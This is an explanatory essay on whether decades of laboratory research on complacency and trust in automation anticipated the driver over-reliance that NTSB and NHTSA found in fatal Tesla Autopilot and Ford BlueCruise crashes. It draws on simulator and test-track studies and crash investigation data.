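# Did laboratory research on trust in automation anticipate the over-reliance found in partial-automation crashes?

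## Partial automation and the evidence to be compared

Partial driving automation combines automatic steering with automatic speed control in a car whose driver must keep watching the road. The standards body SAE International classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. A Level 1 system automates steering or speed but not both. From Level 3 upwards, the system takes over the main job of monitoring the road while it is on.

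Since 2016, US investigators have examined crashes in which a car under partial automation hit something an attentive driver could have seen, and the driver did little or nothing to avoid it. By then, psychologists had spent decades studying how people supervise automatic equipment. How much of the drivers' behavior in these crashes had they already described?

### What the system does and what it leaves to the driver

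The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is the model involved in two fatal crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, analysed in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A driver joining an interstate in one sets a cruising speed and switches on BlueCruise, its partial-automation system. BlueCruise engages only if the lane has visible lines on both sides, the car is in the middle of it, a camera on the steering column detects that she is looking ahead, and her hands are on the wheel. She can then let go of the wheel on highways that Ford has mapped for hands-free driving. The car steers along the lane, holds her chosen speed, slows down behind slower traffic and speeds up again when the lane clears. For most of the trip she does not need to steer or use the pedals, but she gets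 an alert if she looks away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch.

Everything else is still her job. She has to notice hazards, judge whether the car will deal with them, and take over if it won't. That judgment is hard to make when, for example, a car has broken down in her lane. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this deliberately because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current equipment to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at highway speed.

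So the Mach-E may continue at 70 mph, centred in its lane, as it did a minute earlier. This is called a silent failure, meaning that the automation neither handles the situation nor warns the driver about it. Our driver could not have learned of the 65 mph limit from the owner's manual either, because it gives only general warnings about the cruise control.

Autopilot divides the work in much the same way. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes its parts as Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control can run alone, but Autosteer requires it. The Tesla in that investigation gauged the driver's attention from the turning force of hands on the steering wheel, with no camera-based check on the driver's eyes. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only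 on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on any road with adequate lane markings. Engineers call the roads, speeds and conditions for which a system was designed its operational design domain, and Autosteer's was much narrower in the manual than in the software.

Drivers must do this supervisory work, but it is unclear whether partial automation makes them any safer. The NTSB cites a 2024 study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often, and the institute concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience.

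### Over-reliance, complacency, misuse and mode confusion

Over-reliance is the broadest of these terms. The NTSB defines it as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. These are two separate failings, and a driver can commit either without the other. The board adds that people sometimes call over-reliance misuse or automation bias, depending on the situation, and it refers to a 1997 paper by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. The looser usage complicates comparisons between experiments and crashes, because an experiment on one failing may have no bearing on the other.

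Complacency belongs to the monitoring half. It means checking an automated system less often than is warranted by its actual failure rate and the harm a missed failure could cause. An occasional glance is enough if failures are rare and harmless. On a motorway, a single missed failure can kill, so drivers need to check much more often, even when failures are very rare.

Misuse means using the system outside its stated conditions, whether on purpose or without thinking. In the first fatal Autopilot crash that the NTSB investigated, at Williston, Florida, the driver was using the system on roads with crossing traffic. The NTSB concluded that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and could not determine which, but both count as misuse under this definition.

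Mode confusion is a false belief about which automated functions are active. A driver may judge the system's abilities accurately and still be wrong about whether it is on.

The driver on the interstate can show complacency, misuse and mode confusion in one trip. She shows complacency when, after an hour of faultless lane-keeping, she starts reading messages and looks up only occasionally. She shows misuse when she leaves the interstate for a road with junctions and keeps using a system that its maker meant for limited-access highways. In a car where a firm tug on the wheel switches off the automated steering but leaves the cruise control running, she shows mode confusion if she swerves round a pothole, feels the car still holding its speed, and relaxes as if it were still steering. Complacency and misuse are over-reliance under the NTSB's definition. Mode confusion can also leave nobody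 steering the car, but it can happen to a driver whose trust in the system was reasonable.

### Experiments on one side, investigations on the other

The experimental evidence comes mostly from two settings. In a desktop monitoring task, the participant watches an automatic routine do part of a job, usually while doing other work by hand. The researcher makes the routine fail at chosen moments and counts how many failures the participant catches. In a driving simulator, the participant sits in a mock-up of a car that drives itself along a projected road until it meets something it cannot handle. Some researchers have used real cars on closed test tracks. Those studies should be labelled separately because the participants feel real motion and face at least a little danger.

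Experimenters know precisely when the automation failed and where the participant was looking, and they can present the same hazard to people driving manually. But the experiments differ from everyday driving because a session lasts an hour or two, the participant expects something to happen, and nobody gets hurt in a simulator.

Two agencies with different jobs investigate these crashes. The NTSB determines the probable cause of individual crashes. Congress gave it that task and the power to issue safety recommendations, but it does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. Its investigators use vehicle data, phone records, toxicology, the crash site and, when available, interviews. It investigates only a limited number of road crashes a year, though Consumer Reports noted its special interest in new driver-assistance technology. Its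 cases are therefore a selection, and nobody can estimate from them how common such crashes are.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets federal vehicle standards, but when the NTSB (2026) announced its findings on the Ford crashes, it complained of a general lack of federal guidance and standards for Level 2 systems. NHTSA also conducts defect investigations, in which its staff look across many crashes for a product fault that would justify a recall.

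The two agencies can reach different conclusions about the same crash. NHTSA opened a defect investigation after Williston and closed it in January 2017, having found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking. Eight months later, the NTSB named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing cause because it had permitted the driver's prolonged disengagement from the driving task. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because NHTSA asked whether the systems worked as designed, which they did, while the NTSB asked why nobody braked.

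The NTSB publishes full reports on some accidents and shorter briefs on others. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is its full report on the crash in Mountain View, California. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* is its brief on the crash in Culver City, California, and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* is its brief on the one in Delray Beach, Florida. The Culver City Observer reported the board's finding on the Culver City crash in *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019).

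| Crash | Date | Car and system | Probable cause, in short | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida | 7 May 2016 | 2015 Tesla Model S, Autopilot | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver, inattentive through over-reliance, did not react | NTSB, 2017 |
| Culver City, California | 22 January 2018 | 2014 Tesla Model S, Autopilot | Inattentive, over-reliant driver did not respond to a parked fire truck; Autopilot's design permitted disengagement, and he used it against Tesla's guidance | Culver City Observer, 2019 |
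| Mountain View, California | 23 March 2018 | 2017 Tesla Model X, Autopilot | Autopilot steered out of the lane; driver, over-reliant and probably distracted by a phone game, did not respond | NTSB, 2020 |
| Delray Beach, Florida | 1 March 2019 | 2018 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver, inattentive through over-reliance, did not react | NTSB, 2020 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 24 February 2024 | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, BlueCruise | Over-reliant driver, probably distracted by the navigation display, did not respond to a stationary car | NTSB, 2026 |
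| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 3 March 2024 | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, BlueCruise | Driver, impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, did not respond to stationary cars; over-reliance and misuse | NTSB, 2026 |

Over-reliance appears in all six crashes, but the other factors vary a good deal. At Delray Beach, the NTSB also found that Tesla had failed to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA had failed to develop a way of checking such safeguards. The Philadelphia crash involved alcohol and a speed about 27 mph over the limit. In five of the crashes, the car hit a vehicle that was stopped in its lane or crossing it. In the sixth, at Mountain View, the automation steered the car into the wedge of road between the lanes and an exit.

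The word's regular appearance also does not amount to six independent confirmations of the laboratory research, because the NTSB already knew the theory when it read the vehicle data. In its Williston analysis, the board wrote that people are poor at monitoring automation and cited psychological papers from 1993 to 2010 in support.

### NHTSA's 956 crashes

NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, covers a large number of crashes and is summarised in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It grew out of an earlier inquiry into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles and others at the roadside. NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The evidence was better for the 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, which staff assessed in detail using on-board video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. The other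 510, running to August 2023, were reported under a 2021 standing order that covers serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and requires manufacturers to report them. For these, staff relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

Slightly under half of the 956 fell into three types:

| Type of crash | Detailed round | Later round | Total | Fatal crashes |
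|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently overrode Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| All three | 251 | 216 | 467 | 13 |

Of the remaining 489 crashes, NHTSA set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because it could not determine what had happened, and 81 because the crash was unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged. Another 75 involved the test version of Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving software, and NHTSA classed the last 37 as "other". So the 956 crashes should not all be described as caused by Autopilot, or even as happening with Autopilot on.

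Frontal crashes made up about a third of the detailed round and 13 per cent of the later one. Drivers or the software may have changed, but so had the route by which cases reached the agency, and that alone could have shifted the mix. The frontal group still deserves the most attention because it contains every fatal crash among the 467, and it is the group that bears on failures to watch the road. The override crashes are the closest evidence in the file to large-scale mode confusion, and the loss-of-traction crashes raise the question of where and when people should use the system at all.

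This time NHTSA did find a safety defect. In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot, and conceded that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA wrote that insufficient controls could lead to "foreseeable driver disengagement". Only the older literature can show whether anyone had foreseen it.

### What counts as a prediction

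The main danger in this comparison is hindsight. Once the Williston crash was in the news, any researcher designing a simulator study knew which failure to look for. A study therefore counts as a prediction only if it was published before the system went on sale. For Autopilot the cut-off is October 2015, when Tesla released Autosteer to owners. For BlueCruise it is 2021, when Ford introduced it; the two Fords that crashed in 2024 were still running version 1.0. Later studies count as explanations. They may be better science than the early work and may better explain why a driver did not brake, but they cannot show that laboratory researchers anticipated the problem.

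A simulator study from 2018 is too late to have predicted anything about Autopilot, but it precedes BlueCruise by three years. It is early enough to count as anticipating the Ford crashes, though it is weaker evidence of foresight than a paper from the 1990s, because the Tesla crashes had already revealed the pattern by 2018.

There are three questions about each mechanism: whether researchers had named it, whether they had its direction right (for instance, that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable), and whether they had its size right. Size is much the hardest to judge. If three in ten drivers hit the obstacle in a simulator, crash files offer no comparable rate, because they omit the drivers who braked in time. Comparing times is more promising. Experimenters measure take-over time, which runs from a request to take control, or from the start of a hazard, to the driver's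 first braking or steering. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been in view.

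## Watching automation that rarely fails

A driver trying partial automation for the first time will probably watch it closely, checking the lane markings and the car ahead. She finds nothing wrong, and checking takes some effort, so she starts to check less often. The car drives just as well while she looks elsewhere, so even after an hour of good driving she can't tell whether she is checking too rarely. If the car then meets something it can't handle and fails without warning, she will see the hazard in time only if she happens to look during the few seconds when braking or steering would still help.

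Aviation recognized complacency as a problem long before cars could steer themselves. By 1976, NASA's manual for coding aircraft incidents had a category for it, tied to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues noted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Researchers needed experiments to show that automation was to blame, because a busy crew in an incident file might have missed the same fault while flying by hand.

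### Automation that fails at a steady rate

The NTSB still cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), published in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments, with 40 people in all, using a flight simulation on a desktop computer. The 1992 report, which the same laboratory wrote for the US Navy, gives a fuller account of an experiment with 24 participants aged 19 to 43, almost certainly one of these two.

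These participants had three jobs on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges that the computer mostly monitored for them. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, the failure was silent, like the Mach-E's. The green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

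For some participants the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent), and for others it caught nine (56.25 per cent). For a third group it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

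The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Later reviews give averages for the published experiment of 82 per cent under variable reliability and 33 per cent under constant reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the effect appeared after about 20 minutes under automatic control. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group then improved but still did not match the variable group.

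The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes did about as badly as people whose automation missed two. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that people stop checking because checks go unrewarded, since someone with seven faults to find is often rewarded for looking. Parasuraman and colleagues preferred the psychologist Ellen Langer's explanation that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. If so, consistency matters, and drivers see a lot of it when using partial automation on a motorway. But there were probably only about six people at each constant level of reliability, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

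The other experiment is at least as important for cars. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. A 1989 air-traffic simulation had a similar result. Its participants' job was to monitor, and they were no worse at spotting conflicts that the computer aid had missed than at spotting the same conflicts without the aid.

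In principle, a driver using partial automation also has only one task, which is to monitor. Taken at face value, the 1993 result predicts trouble mainly when the driver is doing something else as well as watching the road. The researchers had to assign the other tasks, whereas drivers usually choose their own.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. This fits the original experiment, in which participants knew from the start that the automation would miss things.

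### Early failures in driving simulators

In 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder tried the same thing with cars. They put twelve drivers in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, then made the cruise control fail. Four drivers hit the car in front. This was Level 1 automation, so the drivers were still steering and had good reason to look ahead.

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, described simulator work that covered automatic steering as well as cruise control. Their early results also showed that a significant proportion of drivers could not take back control effectively when the automation failed. They thought the cause was underload, meaning the automation had left drivers with too little to do.

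Two years later, *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, by de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, examined much more extensive automation than cruise control. On an automated highway, cars would drive themselves in close lines called platoons. Twenty people rode in a simulated platoon, sometimes one second behind the next car, sometimes a quarter of a second behind it, and sometimes at the front. In the emergency, the automation stopped managing speed properly, and the participant had to take over to avoid ending up 0.1 metres from the vehicle ahead.

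De Waard and colleagues found that only half of the participants did so. *Automatisch rijden*, a later set of lecture slides by de Waard, lists 50 per cent under "no response", so the rest were not just slow. Automated driving also lowered participants' physiological activation and self-reported mental effort, which is consistent with underload.

These results may not fully carry over to an Autopilot driver, because the automated highway was supposed to do more than any Level 2 system does. At 70 mph, a quarter-second gap is about 26 feet, which is too close for anyone to supervise the car usefully. Participants may have concluded that supervision wasn't their job, or that a tiny gap was normal. Partial automation lies somewhere between this system and the one in the cruise-control experiment, and in both experiments at least a large minority of participants failed to recover.

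The samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 10 to 65 per cent for four out of twelve, and about 27 to 73 per cent for ten out of twenty. Still, both experiments were published at least 16 years before Tesla released Autosteer, so they count as predictions that drivers who let automation control the car may do nothing when it fails.

### How often should a driver look?

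Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments of this kind had not shown complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her time among them and will miss some faults even if she divides it as well as possible, so missing a failure doesn't by itself prove she was complacent. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often a person should look and show that she looked less often. The 1993 experiment counted the failures people caught, which is only indirect evidence of how often they looked.

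This objection is fair, but it does not invalidate the 1993 result. Averaged over a session, the variable group's automation missed four or five faults every ten minutes, midway between the two constant levels, so that group had no more reason overall to check. It still caught far more of the missed faults than the constant group did. Its tracking and fuel management were no worse, so the extra checks seem to have done no harm. This suggests that the constant group checked too seldom by any sensible standard, though the experiment can't show by how much.

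A rough optimum for a car is easy to work out. Suppose the car travels at 70 mph and meets a hazard it won't handle once every 10,000 miles, or once every 143 hours. Suppose the hazard is in view for 12 seconds, about as long as the stopped Honda was in the driver's line of sight at San Antonio, and the driver needs the last four seconds to react and brake to a stop. A look is then useful only during the first eight seconds. Assume for now that a look takes no time and always reveals the hazard.

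Suppose a driver can catch a hazard only if she looks within eight seconds of its appearing. If she looks every eight seconds, she catches every hazard. If she looks every 16 seconds, she misses half of them, and if she looks every 80 seconds, she misses nine in ten. In general, if she looks every *g* seconds and has *w* seconds to catch a hazard, she misses a share of 1 − *w*/*g* whenever *g* is longer than *w*.

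Now give each look a small cost *c*, for the effort or the interrupted conversation, and each crash a large cost *L*. If hazards arrive at a rate of *λ* per second, her total cost per second is:

*c*/*g* + *λL*(1 − *w*/*g*) = *λL* + (*c* − *λLw*)/*g*

The right-hand side implies that she should look either every eight seconds or never, even if the car is fairly reliable. If the burden of a look is less than *λLw*, the total falls as the gap between looks shrinks to eight seconds, and looking more often than that gains nothing. If the burden is greater, the total is lowest when she never looks.

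With these numbers, a look is worthwhile if it costs less than about one 64,000th of the cost of a crash. If a fatal crash costs $10 million, each look is worth about $155. If the crash causes only a $20,000 repair bill, each look is worth 31 cents. Making the car ten times more reliable would cut these values to a tenth but leave the best gap between looks at eight seconds, because that gap depends on how long the hazard is visible. If a car ahead swerves and uncovers a stopped vehicle only five seconds away, the useful window is one second, and the driver has to watch almost continuously.

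She would also make about 64,000 looks for each one that mattered. Experience would mislead her, because looking once a minute for thousands of miles would feel just as safe as looking every eight seconds. The laboratory participants had a much easier task, because even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed 12 times an hour, about 1,700 times as often as the car in this example.

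### Looking and still missing it

People can look at a hazard and still miss it, which the calculation didn't account for. One reason is that attention fades. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

In a 2018 study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants rode in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and their only task was to watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. In another 40-minute simulated drive, detection was also worse when the monitoring was more demanding, either because there were more events to check or because participants could not tell where a hazard would appear. These experiments came too late to predict the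 Autopilot crashes, but they make the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do less reassuring.

They also complicate the idea of underload. Participants in the second of these drives reported high workload and stress, whereas de Waard's participants reported less effort than in normal driving. The instructions may explain the difference, since constantly looking for hazards is more tiring than sitting in a car that appears to need no help. A Level 2 driver who follows the manual has to keep looking for hazards, and she can make the drive restful by no longer doing so.

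People also miss things they rarely see, even when they are looking straight at them. In its analysis of the San Antonio crash, the NTSB cites two laboratory studies of how much people take in from brief views of road scenes. In Wolfe and others (2019), half of the scenes contained a hazard. The researchers adjusted the clip length until viewers were right 80 per cent of the time, which took about a quarter of a second for younger people and 0.45 seconds for older ones. In Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials.

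The two results are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Wolfe and others fixed the accuracy in advance and measured the time needed to reach it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, published in 2026, notes that researchers have also found the same effect of rarity for road hazards in a driving simulator, and that such effects tend to grow as targets become rarer. In its experiments, people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to a hazard that came with a warning sound when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. Other differences between the two experiments may explain part of that gap.

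Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether rare hazards stand out if they are dangerous enough. They combined the earlier detection results with danger ratings of the same videos from 48 other drivers, and found that viewers missed even highly dangerous hazards when they were rare.

If each brief look in the worked example independently has a 57 per cent chance of missing the hazard, one look every eight seconds is far from enough. The driver needs four looks in the useful window, or one every two seconds, to bring the risk of missing it down to about 11 per cent. Assuming independence could understate the risk, because whatever hid the hazard the first time may hide it again. It could also overstate the risk, because a stopped car looks bigger at each glance and she can always look for longer. A 1 per cent rate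 is also still about 640 times as high as one useful look in 64,000.

The NTSB found that in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Those glances were about as long as the laboratory clips. Traffic was sparse at 9:48 p.m., and he had little reason to expect a stationary car in the middle lane. He later told police that he believed a vehicle had stopped in the lane but that he had not seen it clearly.

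Rarity cannot fully explain what went wrong, because a driver without automation has just as little reason to expect a stopped car on an empty interstate. But she has to keep looking at the road to stay in her lane, which gives her many chances to notice the car even if she isn't expecting one. Lane-centring removes that need, so noticing the car depends more on each look, at the moment when rarity makes each look least reliable.

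### The NTSB's "decades of research"

In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB wrote that decades of research "have conclusively shown" that people have significant limits in maintaining attention, which make them poorly suited to monitoring automation and prone to complacency. The board is right that the research is decades old. Complacency was an official category of aircraft incident in 1976, and an experiment had produced it by 1992. By 1999, drivers in simulators had done nothing when their automated cars failed. Researchers had therefore named the problem and shown that people could rely too much on automation well before Autopilot went on sale.

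"Conclusively" is too strong for so broad a claim. The board cites three works for it, including the 1993 paper, in which people monitored very well when they had no other task. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people monitor badly when other tasks compete for their attention, when they have been watching for a long time, or when the event they are watching for almost never happens. The board also says the research spans various industries, but all three works it cites there concern aviation. The simulator experiments of the 1990s would have been closer to the case.

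The San Antonio crash fits the narrower claim well. The driver was also attending to the navigation display, and the hazard was rare. Prolonged monitoring is a less likely factor, because he had been driving for only about 30 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. He also seems to have understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, much as the participants in the 1993 study knew that their automation was imperfect.

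The time scale fits less well. In the laboratory, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear among people who were new to the system. This driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. He didn't use BlueCruise for all of those miles, but he had far longer to develop habits in using it than any participant in these experiments.

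## Trust and mistaken beliefs about what the car can do

An owner who has driven as far as the San Antonio driver has seen the car slow behind trucks and hold its lane through bends, and she comes to believe it will probably handle whatever happens next. Such expectations affect how often she looks up and how she responds to what she sees. She may notice a stopped vehicle and not brake because she thinks her car is about to.

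### How trust guides reliance

Psychologists study these expectations under the heading of trust. John Lee and Katrina See set out the standard account in their review *Trust in Automation* (2004), eleven years before Tesla released Autosteer. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People need trust because they have to decide whether to rely on equipment that is too complicated for them to understand fully.

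In Lee and See's account, people get information about a system from using it, from other people, and from the way its maker presents it. They form beliefs from this information, and those beliefs shape how much they trust the system. Their trust influences whether they rely on it, as do their workload and their confidence in their own skill. Once they rely on the system, they see how it performs, which gives them new information for forming beliefs about it.

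Calibration is the match between a driver's trust and the system's actual performance. A driver who trusts the system too much is likely to misuse it, and one who trusts it too little turns down useful help. Lee and See also asked whether a person's trust is specific to particular functions and situations or applies to the system as a whole. The distinction matters for a car like the Mach-E, which is good at following a lane but poor at stopping for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. A driver who trusts BlueCruise equally in every situation could have about the right amount of trust on average but far too much trust in its ability to stop for a stationary vehicle.

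The account also implies that drivers will trust automation too much if its failures are rare and silent. Experience corrects a driver's trust only if she meets failures and notices them, and most trips contain none. Experiments that Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray published in 1996 had already given some support for a link between trust and monitoring. In a simulated pasteurization plant, people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

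### Raising and lowering trust in a simulator

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, looked for the same link in a driving simulator. Their 35 participants worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to check on the car, and participants rated how much they trusted the car. Those who reported more trust checked less often, and those whose trust grew during the session tended to check less as it grew.

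This correlation doesn't show which came first. Someone who seldom checks also sees few of the car's mistakes, and may trust it more for that reason. In *Introduction matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler addressed this problem by manipulating trust directly. Forty participants received an introduction designed to either promote or lower trust, then took a 17-minute highway drive in an automated car. According to Realtime Technologies (2019), a simulator company, one group heard about the benefits of automated driving and the other about what could go wrong.

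The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. The trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the side task. Midway through the drive, everyone had to take control to avoid an obstacle. The trust-promoted group did so 1.15 seconds later on average, and a car at 70 mph travels about 118 feet in that time. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about one time in 50.

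The drive also included two situations in which taking over was optional, and accounts of how the groups responded conflict. According to the study's abstract, the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the automation, but Realtime Technologies reported that the trust-lowered group took control 2.5 times more often. The company's account fits the other results much better, so the groups may be reversed in the abstract.

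A bigger limitation is that the simulated car was a Level 3 system. Its driver may look away until it issues a take-over request, so nobody in the trust-promoted group broke the rules by attending to the side task. A Level 2 driver gets no such request in a silent failure. The experiment is still good evidence that trust causes late reactions, because the researchers decided which introduction each person received. *Under pressure*, which simulated both silent and explicit failures in an automated car, supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is only correlational. People who did not resume control after a failure gave higher trust scores than those who did.

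### Watching the obstacle and waiting for the car

In all these experiments, trusting drivers could have reacted badly simply because they were looking elsewhere. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers who were looking at the hazard. The researchers and their 106 participants all worked for Volvo, though none of the participants' jobs involved developing automation.

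Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track, with a safety driver on board. For 30 minutes the car drove itself almost faultlessly, following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The cars then approached an obstacle in the lane, either a bag full of garbage or an inflatable car. Participants could see it for a few seconds while coming through a bend, more than ten seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid it again until about three seconds before impact, when that car swerved around it.

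In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car was designed to be able to drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should supervise it with their hands off the wheel. Eleven participants looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, and afterwards pressed the accelerator when asked to brake. The car braked by itself, and only one person had started steering before it did. Participants rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at about 6 out of 7, but the wording of the instructions encouraged high ratings.

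In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual explaining that the sensors had limitations and that the driver must supervise continuously. They also got reminders if they looked away too long. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did not intervene. The 60 people in the third experiment had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they saw videos of situations where the driver has to brake or steer. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

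| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle, and the rate did not differ significantly among the five groups. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision. When asked what had happened, the drivers who crashed mostly said that they had trusted the car or had realized too late that they needed to act. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag.

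In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020) went back to the video of these 76 drivers and timed their reactions. They compared the 46 who had reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with the 26 who had reported low trust. Both groups first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle, with no significant difference between them. But the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

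These drivers had generally had a chance to see the hazard. Many failed because they wrongly expected the car to deal with it, whereas an inattentive driver fails because she doesn't know it is there. Telling these drivers to look at the road would not have helped, since all but one of the 76 were looking at it throughout the last two seconds.

Waiting to see what the car will do is riskier than it feels. In the first experiment, when the car did brake for the obstacle, it started two seconds before impact. At 70 km/h, a driver who waits until then has 39 metres left when she realises the car isn't braking. If she takes a second to react, she travels another 19 metres, leaving about 20, and she needs about 24 to stop even with hard braking. She hits the obstacle at roughly 30 km/h unless she can steer round it.

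However, the crashes can't be separated from inattention as cleanly as the study's title suggests. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although they had been looking at the road when it first came into view. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the drivers' glances during the preceding half-hour, in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed appeared to show surprise later than those who didn't, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

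The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers collected them after the event. Drivers had an obvious reason to give a rating that fit what they had just done, whether they had driven into the bag without braking or swerved. Körber and colleagues' experiment avoids that problem but did not test partial automation. The two studies have different main weaknesses, so they support each other fairly well.

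A test track may create trust that drivers wouldn't have on a motorway. Some drivers said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't be dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees might also reasonably assume that Volvo would not let them get hurt. The 28 per cent should therefore not be read as an estimate of how often drivers would do this in traffic, but the setting is unlikely to explain all 21 crashes.

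### What drivers expected of the cars that crashed

NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot in a different way. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA blamed a mismatch in the design. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a large share of control, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on the driver were weak. According to NHTSA, the gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

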